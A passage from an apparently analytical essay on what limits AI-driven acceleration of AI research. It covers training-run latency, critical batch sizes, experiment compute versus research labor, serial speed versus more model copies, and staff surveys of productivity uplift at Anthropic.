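The same kind of limit applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. According to *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), larger batches can efficiently replace sequential updates only up to a critical size. Each attempt is also sequential, because a language model writes one token at a time.

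### The latency limit on very large runs

However many chips share a multiplication, it can't take less time than the chips need to start the calculation and exchange results. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this minimum delay, or latency, at about nine microseconds. They used it to estimate the largest run that a company could finish in three months:

minimum training time = 4 × layers × latency × (training tokens / batch size)

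With 100 layers, each update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allows about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per update, that is almost 9 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model with about 440 trillion weights by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. Training it would take about 2 × 10^31 arithmetic operations, and adding more chips would not allow a larger run in that time.

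Efficiency would start to fall much sooner, at about 2 × 10^28 operations, because the chips would spend too much time moving data. That was still around a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the industry to reach that size in about three years.

Several developments have since made these limits look more distant. The latency limit rises with the square of the batch size, and companies now use batches larger than the 4 million tokens in the estimate. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that Llama 3's batch size grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, and MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million. If batches of 16 million tokens are still efficient for a very large model, the limit is 16 times higher. If batches of 128 million are too, it is about 1,000 times higher, but the batches these companies used may have been above the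 critical size.

Better training methods may also help. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) describes Muon, a newer method of updating weights, as having a larger critical batch size than the standard method. *Muon* (2025) tested the method with batches of up to 8 million tokens and found that its advantage held or grew as batches got larger.

Newer hardware mainly makes data easier to move. The 2024 estimate assumed groups of eight chips with fast connections inside each group. Eassa reports in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on GB200 NVL72 systems, which each connect 72 chips. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, the largest efficient run rose to 4 × 10^29 operations when every chip in the cluster had fast connections to all the others, and to 5 × 10^31 when latency was also cut tenfold.

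Growth in the size of training runs also slowed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of initial training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but it broke that trend. Even a model on the trend would have been well below the point at which efficiency was expected to fall.

The same formulas suggest that today's runs could be far shorter. If latency were the only limit, a run of 10^26 operations could finish in less than five hours under the 2024 assumptions. Data movement is a tighter constraint, but a company with 14 times as many chips as it would need to finish in three months could still finish in about a week without much loss of efficiency. These figures are optimistic because they ignore hardware failures and reinforcement learning. But they imply that a shortage of chips accounts for most of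 the time a large training run takes, and sequential steps for only a small part.

### How long companies choose to train

Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months around 2027 and then stop growing, because longer runs would not be worthwhile. That trend extrapolates to about six months for a leading run in mid-2026.

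Nine months is an economic limit on the length of a training run. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the best length for the run is 1/g years. Epoch AI estimated that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips do 1.35 times as much computation for the same price. The rate is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, which gives 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the best length could be anywhere from six to 14 months.

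By this calculation, if AI made algorithmic progress ten times faster, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month. A month of training on the same chips uses about an eighth as much compute as 8.6 months, but the better algorithms would more than make up for the difference. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion that treat a training run of several months as a fixed delay therefore assume that companies would keep doing runs of that length even when shorter runs would work better.

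The stages after the main run may be harder to shorten. The technical report *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model much smaller than the leading ones. Its initial training took 23 days and used 235,000 chip-hours. Post-training, the final stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, took around ten days but used only about 4,000 chip-hours. The report attributes this stage's inefficient use of chips to small batches, frequent synchronization and the need to generate text one token at a time. The developers also used far fewer chips for post-training, so adding more might have shortened it.

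### Too little compute or too long a chain

People often confuse a shortage of experiment compute with experiments that depend on one another, because both leave researchers waiting for results.

Suppose a research program has ten experiments that each occupy a cluster of chips for two weeks. The program takes 20 weeks on one cluster, or two weeks on ten clusters if the experiments are independent. A laboratory with one cluster could also save time by making each experiment use fewer chips, so that several can run on it at once.

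If researchers need the result of each experiment to design the next, the program takes 20 weeks whether they have one cluster or ten, because nine of the ten would sit idle. The extra chips help only if they can speed up a single experiment. Otherwise, to finish sooner, the laboratory has to run shorter experiments or fewer of them in a row.

Real projects are often closer to the first case than they look. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes training runs for models with 15 million to 7 billion weights. Each run took from under an hour to about three days on an eight-chip machine. The whole study used more than 20,000 chip-hours, which would have taken one such machine at least 104 days. With enough machines to do them all at once, the main runs would have taken about three days, after some preliminary runs to choose the settings.

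Experiments use a large share of AI companies' computing power. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of the compute that companies use to develop models goes to things other than final training runs, including experiments at various scales, producing artificial training data and training models that they never release. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the testing before one large training run now uses as much compute as training an entire model did 18 months earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, 2026). Neither source shows how many of the experiments have to happen in sequence.

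### Can research labor replace compute?

A shortage of experiment compute would matter less if more researchers could make up for it, for example by choosing better experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and experiment compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training.

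Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of labor and compute for the research they do, so that σ links relative prices to the amount of compute per employee:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This version gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace compute.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models:

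near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x represents the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

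The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought much more compute per employee as its price fell, as they would if compute could replace labor. But they also spent a growing share of their money on compute while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, as they would if researchers were of little use without such experiments.

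Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model depends largely on which of the two versions is used. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ/β to be above 1, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if new ideas become easier to find as technology improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments in their second version is therefore constant by assumption. Using a different ratio throughout would not change either estimate of σ, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The first result also depends on how they calculated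 the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1.

Their model also assumes that better algorithms provide more AI labor but no more experiments. But if a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. This would weaken the bottleneck unless every useful experiment required the largest model the chips could train.

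Even if σ were very high, a program of ten dependent experiments would still take 20 weeks unless the additional researchers found a way to shorten it or skip some of the experiments.

### Small experiments and early stopping

The most common way to shorten an experiment is to run it at a smaller scale. If a two-day test on a small model could replace each of the two-week experiments, ten in a row would take 20 days. One full-sized experiment to check the final result would bring the total to 34 days, instead of 140. Companies already work this way to some extent. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), the experiments that inform Anthropic's large training runs are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its compute.

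The small test can give the wrong answer. If each test has a 90% chance of pointing to the right next step, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. The final check would usually reveal that something had gone wrong, but not where.

There is good evidence that researchers can use small models to predict some training settings for larger ones. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size changed similarly during training in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. *OpenGNS* (2026) measured gradient noise in models of several sizes and found that it depended mainly on a model's performance rather than its size, provided that the researchers adjusted the settings for size in a particular way. *Muon* reports that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each update, carried over from a model with 17.5 million weights to one with 203 million.

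These comparisons cover a few numerical settings in models that differ in size by a factor of about ten. They are weak evidence of whether a new design that helps a small model will also help one thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that algorithms that worked well for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. Small models may also lack some abilities, in which case a small experiment can't measure them.

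A convenient substitute for a measurement can fail, as one did for the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating it from the noise in the gradient, which takes far less computing power than training with many batch sizes. The estimate was accurate to within about a factor of ten in their eight tasks, and OpenAI mentioned the method in its report on GPT-3. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly and found that the noise-based estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude. The original derivation assumed a simpler training method than the one used to train language models.

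Another option is to stop experiments early. *LIBRA* mentions two established methods, Hyperband and ASHA, which train many settings for a short time and continue only with the most promising. Merrill and colleagues did something similar when they judged each batch size after 2 billion tokens of a 600-billion-token run. They had to assume that a batch size that had caught up by then would not fall behind later. Early stopping saves compute on bad ideas, but it can also eliminate ideas that start slowly and would have done better in the end.

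### Running future experiments in advance

A laboratory with plenty of chips can start later experiments before the earlier ones finish. Suppose each of the ten experiments has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. The laboratory can run the first experiment and both possible second ones at the same time, then discard the one it didn't need. This completes two steps in two weeks and takes three experiments instead of two. Running experiments for every possible sequence of results saves more time, but the number of experiments grows exponentially with the number of steps covered.

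| Steps completed at once | Total time | Experiments run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 weeks | 10 |
| 2 | 10 weeks | 15 |
| 5 | 4 weeks | 62 |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 1,023 |

With three possible results at each step, finishing in two weeks would take 29,524 experiments. Running experiments one or two steps ahead may be feasible, but running all of them is not, especially with a fixed number of chips.

Good predictions greatly reduce the number of experiments this strategy needs. Suppose researchers can predict each result with 90% accuracy. They run all ten experiments at once, choosing each one assuming their predictions are right. If a prediction is wrong, they keep the results up to that point and start again from there. On average, the program takes 3.8 weeks and 14.5 experiments. If they could only guess, with 50% accuracy, the program would still take only 11 weeks but need about 33 experiments.

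So better judgment can shorten a chain of experiments even if each experiment takes just as long. This is one of the more plausible ways for capable AI researchers to get around the limit, since they could put a great deal of effort into each prediction. But the strategy requires researchers to know the possible results in advance, and it fails if an experiment has to start from the model produced by the previous one. It also works least well for surprising results, which are often the ones that change the direction of research.

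Faster chips avoid these difficulties because they shorten each experiment without requiring anyone to predict its result. Chips that did every step twice as fast would cut the 20-week program to ten. Until such chips arrive, a laboratory can spread each experiment over more of its existing chips, up to a limit set by the critical batch size. That limit is lower for small experiments. By the formula above, the critical batch size is about 400,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and about 36 million for a run on 15 trillion.

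## Faster workers compared with more workers

A company can expand its AI workforce by running more copies or by making each copy faster. On work that divides perfectly, ten copies at normal speed are as useful as one copy at ten times that speed. But if each thought depends on the one before, nine of the ten copies have nothing to do, while the fast copy finishes in a tenth of the time. Increasing serial speed, the rate at which one worker completes consecutive steps, therefore shortens all of the thinking in a project, including the part that can't be divided.

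Making researchers faster also avoids the duplicated work that comes with adding more of them. Having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as making the existing ones 15 times faster if the duplication parameter λ is 0.7, but only five times faster if λ is 0.4.

### Trading copies for speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's weights from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about five milliseconds. If each reading produces one token, one copy of the model can write at most about 190 tokens a second on that machine.

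The chips do little arithmetic in those five milliseconds. They can use the same reading to calculate the next token for many other copies, so extra copies add little cost until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and serial speed. In one of its examples, a company runs a model of this size at 70 tokens a second while using 15% of the hardware's capacity, and the question is whether it could raise either number without lowering the other.

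The company can make each copy faster by running fewer copies on each machine or by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and with enough chips, these exchanges take up most of the time. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt noted in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* that a company willing to use only 5% of each chip's capacity can complete a forward pass (one run through the model's layers) sooner by using many more chips.

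According to *Situational Awareness*, Steinhardt estimated that a company could give up k³ copies to get one copy that is k² times faster. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth. Aschenbrenner used this rule to suggest that a company able to run 100 million automated researchers could instead run a million at 100 times human speed, starting from copies that were already five times as fast as people. A million seems too high, because he got the 100 million by dividing total token output by the rate at which one person thinks, which already counts each five-times-faster copy as five researchers. Applying the rule to 20 million copies leaves about 220,000 at 100 times human speed.

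AI companies now charge more for speed. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait and double for its Fast mode, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. At Anthropic's price and top speed, 20 fast copies cost as much per day as 100 standard ones and produce half as much text. But the fast copies finish a job sooner whenever more than about 1.6% of the thinking is sequential. For a job that would take one standard copy 100 days, with 5% of the thinking sequential, the 20 fast copies need 3.9 days and the 100 standard ones need 6.0.

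A company can run copies at different speeds, with fast ones on the critical path and cheap ones on tasks that can take longer without delaying the project.

### Current speeds

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model's output speed as 103 tokens a second. Some services are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips and writes up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the system doesn't have to keep fetching weights from outside. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a service on Nvidia's more conventional chips that generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one.

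At the earlier estimate of 380 words a minute, a person thinks at about eight tokens a second. Fable 5.2, at 103 tokens a second, is 12 times as fast, and the fastest version of Sol, at 750, is 90 times as fast. But models often need more tokens than a person for the same task. GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day. One copy using that many tokens would need between two and 22 hours at Fable 5.2's speed, or between 18 minutes and three hours at Sol's.

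A model can also finish sooner by using fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks.

Faster writing speeds up only part of the work. Cerebras tested Sol on a benchmark of professional tasks, and Er reports that the Ultrafast version finished them 5.6 times faster, well short of 14. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, then about 12% of the original time went to other things, such as running programs, and even instant writing would have made the tasks only 8.7 times faster.

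### Why many short lines of thought may not replace a long one

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, suggests that some long lines of thought can't be broken into short ones, which would give companies a reason to pay for faster workers. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI and uses Sudoku as an illustration. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard one depend on each other. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra solvers speed up only the easy ones.

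Their formal definition uses circuits of simple logic gates. A problem of size N counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of N and a depth, the length of the longest chain of gates, that grows no faster than some power of log N. Adding a million numbers is parallel, because the pairwise method from the Sandia experiments needs only 20 rounds. Any problem without such a circuit is inherently serial.

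Liu and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that some problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial. Most complexity theorists believe this. The main candidates are P-complete problems, such as working out the output of a given circuit from its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, and skipping ahead is difficult because each gate depends on the results of earlier ones. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of N) can be translated efficiently into circuit evaluation, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would give a fast parallel method for all of these problems.

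A language model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it contains a fixed number of sequential steps. Writing out its reasoning adds more steps, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A thousand copies that each write 1,000 tokens produce as much text as one copy that writes a million, but no chain of reasoning among them is longer than 1,000 tokens. They could build a longer chain by using each other's conclusions, but then some copies would have to wait for others to finish.

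The alternative is to start on later steps by guessing the results of earlier ones, as a laboratory can with experiments. The same exponential growth limits this strategy, because a chain of 40 steps with two possible results each has more than a trillion possible sequences.

Experiments cited by Liu and colleagues fit the hypothesis. On four mathematics benchmarks, models that reasoned for longer did better than models that used the same number of tokens to give many short answers and take a majority vote. On a set of difficult science questions, voting stopped helping while longer reasoning kept improving the results. This evidence is indirect because voting is only one way to use parallel copies, and probably a poor one.

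The theory is also less relevant to AI research than one might expect from the name of the hypothesis, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. We can't use complexity theory to determine how often a research project contains a long chain of reasoning with no shortcut.

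### Sampling many answers

As with the vaccine candidates, running many attempts in parallel can succeed even if most of them fail, as long as a reliable test picks out the successes. Majority voting is a poor substitute for such a test. If copies find the correct answer 5% of the time and give the same wrong answer 30% of the time, voting will usually select that wrong answer, and more attempts make this more likely. Sampling therefore suits proofs that a computer can check and programs that have good tests. It is less useful for choosing a research plan if the only way to compare plans is to carry them out.

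Making more attempts also works better on short chains of steps. A copy that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps correctly in 35% of attempts, so seven attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. For 100 steps, reaching a 95% chance takes about 113,000 attempts.

Checking every step makes the chain much more reliable but does not shorten it. If three copies try each step and a test picks out a correct result before they continue, they have a 90% chance of completing all 100 steps.

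### Four meanings of uplift

"Four times more productive" can mean very different things depending on whether it refers to speed, numbers or something else. After Anthropic published a figure of four times for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research set out four possible meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

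- Serial labor acceleration is how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as well off as it is with AI.
- Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be, without AI, for the company to be as well off. The new people have similar skills and knowledge to the existing ones.
- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
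- The fraction of work done by AI can refer to lines of code, hours of work or some other measure.

Making workers faster and adding more workers can have widely different effects, even in a simple case. For example, researchers might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and 28 on everything else before AI makes their coding 30 times faster. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two kinds of work is 1, they keep dividing their time the same way. They now produce code that would once have taken 360 hours, but much of it is code they would not have bothered to write before. Their research output rises by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8.

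| Measure | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | 2.8 times | 30^0.3 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 4.3 times | 4.3^0.7 = 2.8, with λ at 0.7 |
| Current work acceleration | 9.7 times | (360 + 28) / 40 |
| Fraction of work done by AI | 93% | 360 / (360 + 28) |

Someone who put the 93% into Amdahl's formula would get a limit of almost 14 times, five times the true gain.

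Even serial labor acceleration overstates how much faster AI improves, because experiment compute doesn't grow with it. Greenblatt's rough formula for the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it, is

progress multiplier = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

If people work four times faster and experiment compute stays the same, research advances about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times faster, compared with 1.5 times faster in the example above, where AI does 93% of the work.

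He chose the exponents by judgment. He considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labor, which would put the overall effect of a fourfold acceleration between 1.3 and 2.1 times. He also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, but AI researchers might eventually provide a much larger increase.

### The slow corporations argument

Greenblatt examined these larger increases with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

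| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

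NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over the research, with 200,000 copies working 50 times faster than people for one year. Part of that speedup comes from working day and night, which triples the hours. Each copy would do 50 years of work, but experiments would still have to fit into one real year, so Greenblatt asks readers to ignore the extra computer time that 50 real years would provide.

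SlowCorp has so little labor that it seems bound to make much less progress than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. He argues that if cutting labor by that much slows research tenfold, a comparable increase should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only a little faster than NormalCorp has to explain why increasing labor from today's level would matter so much less than cutting it.

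He deliberately made the two increases in labor similar. Each step multiplies working time by 50. The workforce grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second, but he assumes more duplicated work in the second, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.3. Each increase in staff is then worth about as much as tripling everyone's speed, so each step multiplies effective labor by around 160. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage therefore comes from speed. One commenter worried that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, but even if the extra workers added nothing, the fiftyfold increase in speed would remain.

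A σ below 1 between labor and compute would explain the asymmetry. Suppose the two are equally important at NormalCorp. If σ is 1, 160 times less labor makes research 13 times slower, and 160 times more makes it 13 times faster. If σ is 0.5, the same decrease makes research 80 times slower, while the same increase makes it only twice as fast. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat with land and water, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but having 100 times as much hardly improves it.

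He doubts that AI research works this way near its current mix of labor and compute. He points out that computing power for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so the range in which neither input is a bottleneck can't be narrow. A commenter replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in the same way, because the largest models grew too. When Whitfill and Wu made the same distinction, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, so that it could run many experiments close to their full size. He estimated that this would set AutomatedCorp back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which would be worthwhile if research then went 20 times faster. But this works only if the smaller models are capable enough for the experiments to be informative. The commenter observed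 that researchers probably couldn't have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2.

Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have as much computing power. To them, NormalCorp would look as AutomatedCorp looks to us, so we should expect similar gains from both steps unless we have some reason to think our position is special. One possible reason is that companies decide how many chips to buy partly according to how much their researchers can do with them, so the aliens' companies would presumably have bought fewer.

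SlowCorp may also be an unfair comparison because its researchers have no time to adapt to having 625,000 chips each, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Another commenter argued that an industry that had always had so few researchers would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not by as much as Greenblatt's argument requires. A week is also a short time for people to start and finish a project. AutomatedCorp would have to adapt to an unfamiliar ratio too, with one chip per researcher, but it would have 50 years of working time to do so.

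These objections make the figures of 10 and 20 hard to rely on. Readers who already think σ is close to 1 will find the figures reasonable, while those who think it is 0.5 can consistently reject them.

### The 100-day project at ten times human speed

The 100-day research project had 70 days of work that AI copies could divide, 20 days of experiments and 10 days of human review. Ten copies working at human speed cut it to 37 days. If the ten copies each work at ten times human speed, the 70 days become 0.7. If the company also lets an AI system do the review at that speed, the 10 days become one. The experiments still take 20 days, so the project takes 21.7 days, about 4.6 times as fast as the original.

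A hundred copies at human speed would also cut the 70 days to 0.7, because all of that work can be divided among them. Speed becomes more valuable if some of the work has to be done in sequence. If 10 of the 70 days are a single chain of reasoning, the hundred slower copies need 10.6 days for this part of the project, and the ten fast ones need 1.6. Adding one day of review and 20 days of experiments in both cases brings the totals to 31.6 and 22.6 days.

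In the original version, the fast copies spend 92% of the project waiting for experiments. Making them another ten times faster would save only a day and a half. While the experiments take 20 days, no increase in the copies' speed could make the project more than five times faster.

Faster analysis can shorten the gaps between experiments. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning, but that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. This works only when each round takes a few hours at most.

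## Estimates of how far AI speeds up AI research

The 100-day project used invented numbers. Nobody has directly measured the share of research at a real AI company that AI has not sped up. That would require knowing how long each kind of task took before AI and how long it takes now, and companies have published only fragments of this information.

They have published more about speedups, and one can run Amdahl's formula backward from a speedup to a share. If AI makes some tasks S times faster and the whole process x times faster, then

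unaccelerated share = (1/x − 1/S) / (1 − 1/S)

This is the Karp–Flatt measure with S in place of the number of workers. The overall speedup alone doesn't determine the unaccelerated share. If research goes twice as fast, AI may be doing half of it instantly and leaving the other half unaccelerated, or it may have made every task twice as fast. Without knowing S, we can say only that the unaccelerated share is at most 1/x, where x is the overall speedup.

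### Code and the people who review it

According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Engineers still direct Claude and review its code, and researchers also have to choose and interpret experiments, so these figures don't show that AI does 80% of the work or that research goes eight times faster. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does things that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes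 would have taken a person four years, but they didn't save four years of work, because Anthropic would not have had someone spend that long on them.

The eightfold rise is still evidence about bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa of METR used it to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needs as much planning, testing and discussion, then the engineer could produce only twice as much code even if coding took no time at all. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of the time. It probably didn't, so either the other work also became faster or the new code needs less of it.

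Anthropic cites Amdahl's law. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and its staff now have more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue. But review doesn't take a fixed amount of time per line of code. If engineers spent more than an eighth of their time on review in 2024, they could not review eight times as much code at the same pace even if they did nothing else, so they must be reviewing faster, checking less closely or relying on AI. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

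Choosing what to do next may be harder to speed up. Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged their suggestions. In 64% of cases, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that AI can catch some bad decisions but can't yet take over all the decisions that researchers make well.

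### Asking the staff

The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models describe how it tested them, and some include surveys of its own staff. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive. The mean was 152%, or about 2.5 times their productivity without AI. With so few people, one high answer can noticeably raise the mean. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that answer out would lower the mean to about 2.2 times.

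Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview puts the figure at about four times, using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers. *When AI builds itself* describes what was probably the same survey, a poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing around four times as much with AI as without it, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes projects that people take on only because AI makes them easy. The rise from 2.5 to four doesn't measure the improvement between the two models, because Anthropic used different samples and different averages.

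People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 trial in which AI reduced programmers' productivity, and a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

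Other evidence in the Mythos Preview card makes a fourfold gain in research seem doubtful. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and that in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

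In Redwood Research's post on the survey, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity or how carefully people had answered. He guessed that AI helped Anthropic as much as making everyone work 1.55 times faster would, or 1.75 times faster for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed employees would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. He suggested surveying people who understand the different meanings of the question, even if they are not a representative sample, and preferably having an outside organization run the survey.

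### From faster people to faster progress

Even if the fourfold figure were right, AI progress would speed up by less. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, which raises the speedup of people's work to the power 0.55, a fourfold speedup of that work would make algorithmic research 2.15 times as fast and AI progress overall 1.75 times as fast.

| How many times faster everyone works | Algorithmic research | Overall AI progress |
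|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 (the survey, taken literally) | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

The last row matters because Anthropic's conversion is very different. The Mythos Preview card estimates that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of around 40 times, about ten times the uplift Anthropic observed. Greenblatt's formula gives a doubling at 5.3 times, and he understands that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives one at about eight times. He doesn't trust his formula for speedups as large as 40 times, but his numbers would have to change a lot to match Anthropic's. If algorithmic research accounts for two-thirds of progress, the exponent would have to fall from 0.55 to about 0.25, below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that he considers plausible.

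An exponent of 0.25 would mean that research responds much more weakly to labor, probably because it depends heavily on experiments. Anthropic mentioned that researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale, but it did not give the elasticity it used. Under both Anthropic's conversion and Greenblatt's, a fourfold uplift would not double the pace of progress, but the uplift needed to double it differs between the two by a factor of almost eight.

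### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach starts with how fast the models are improving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

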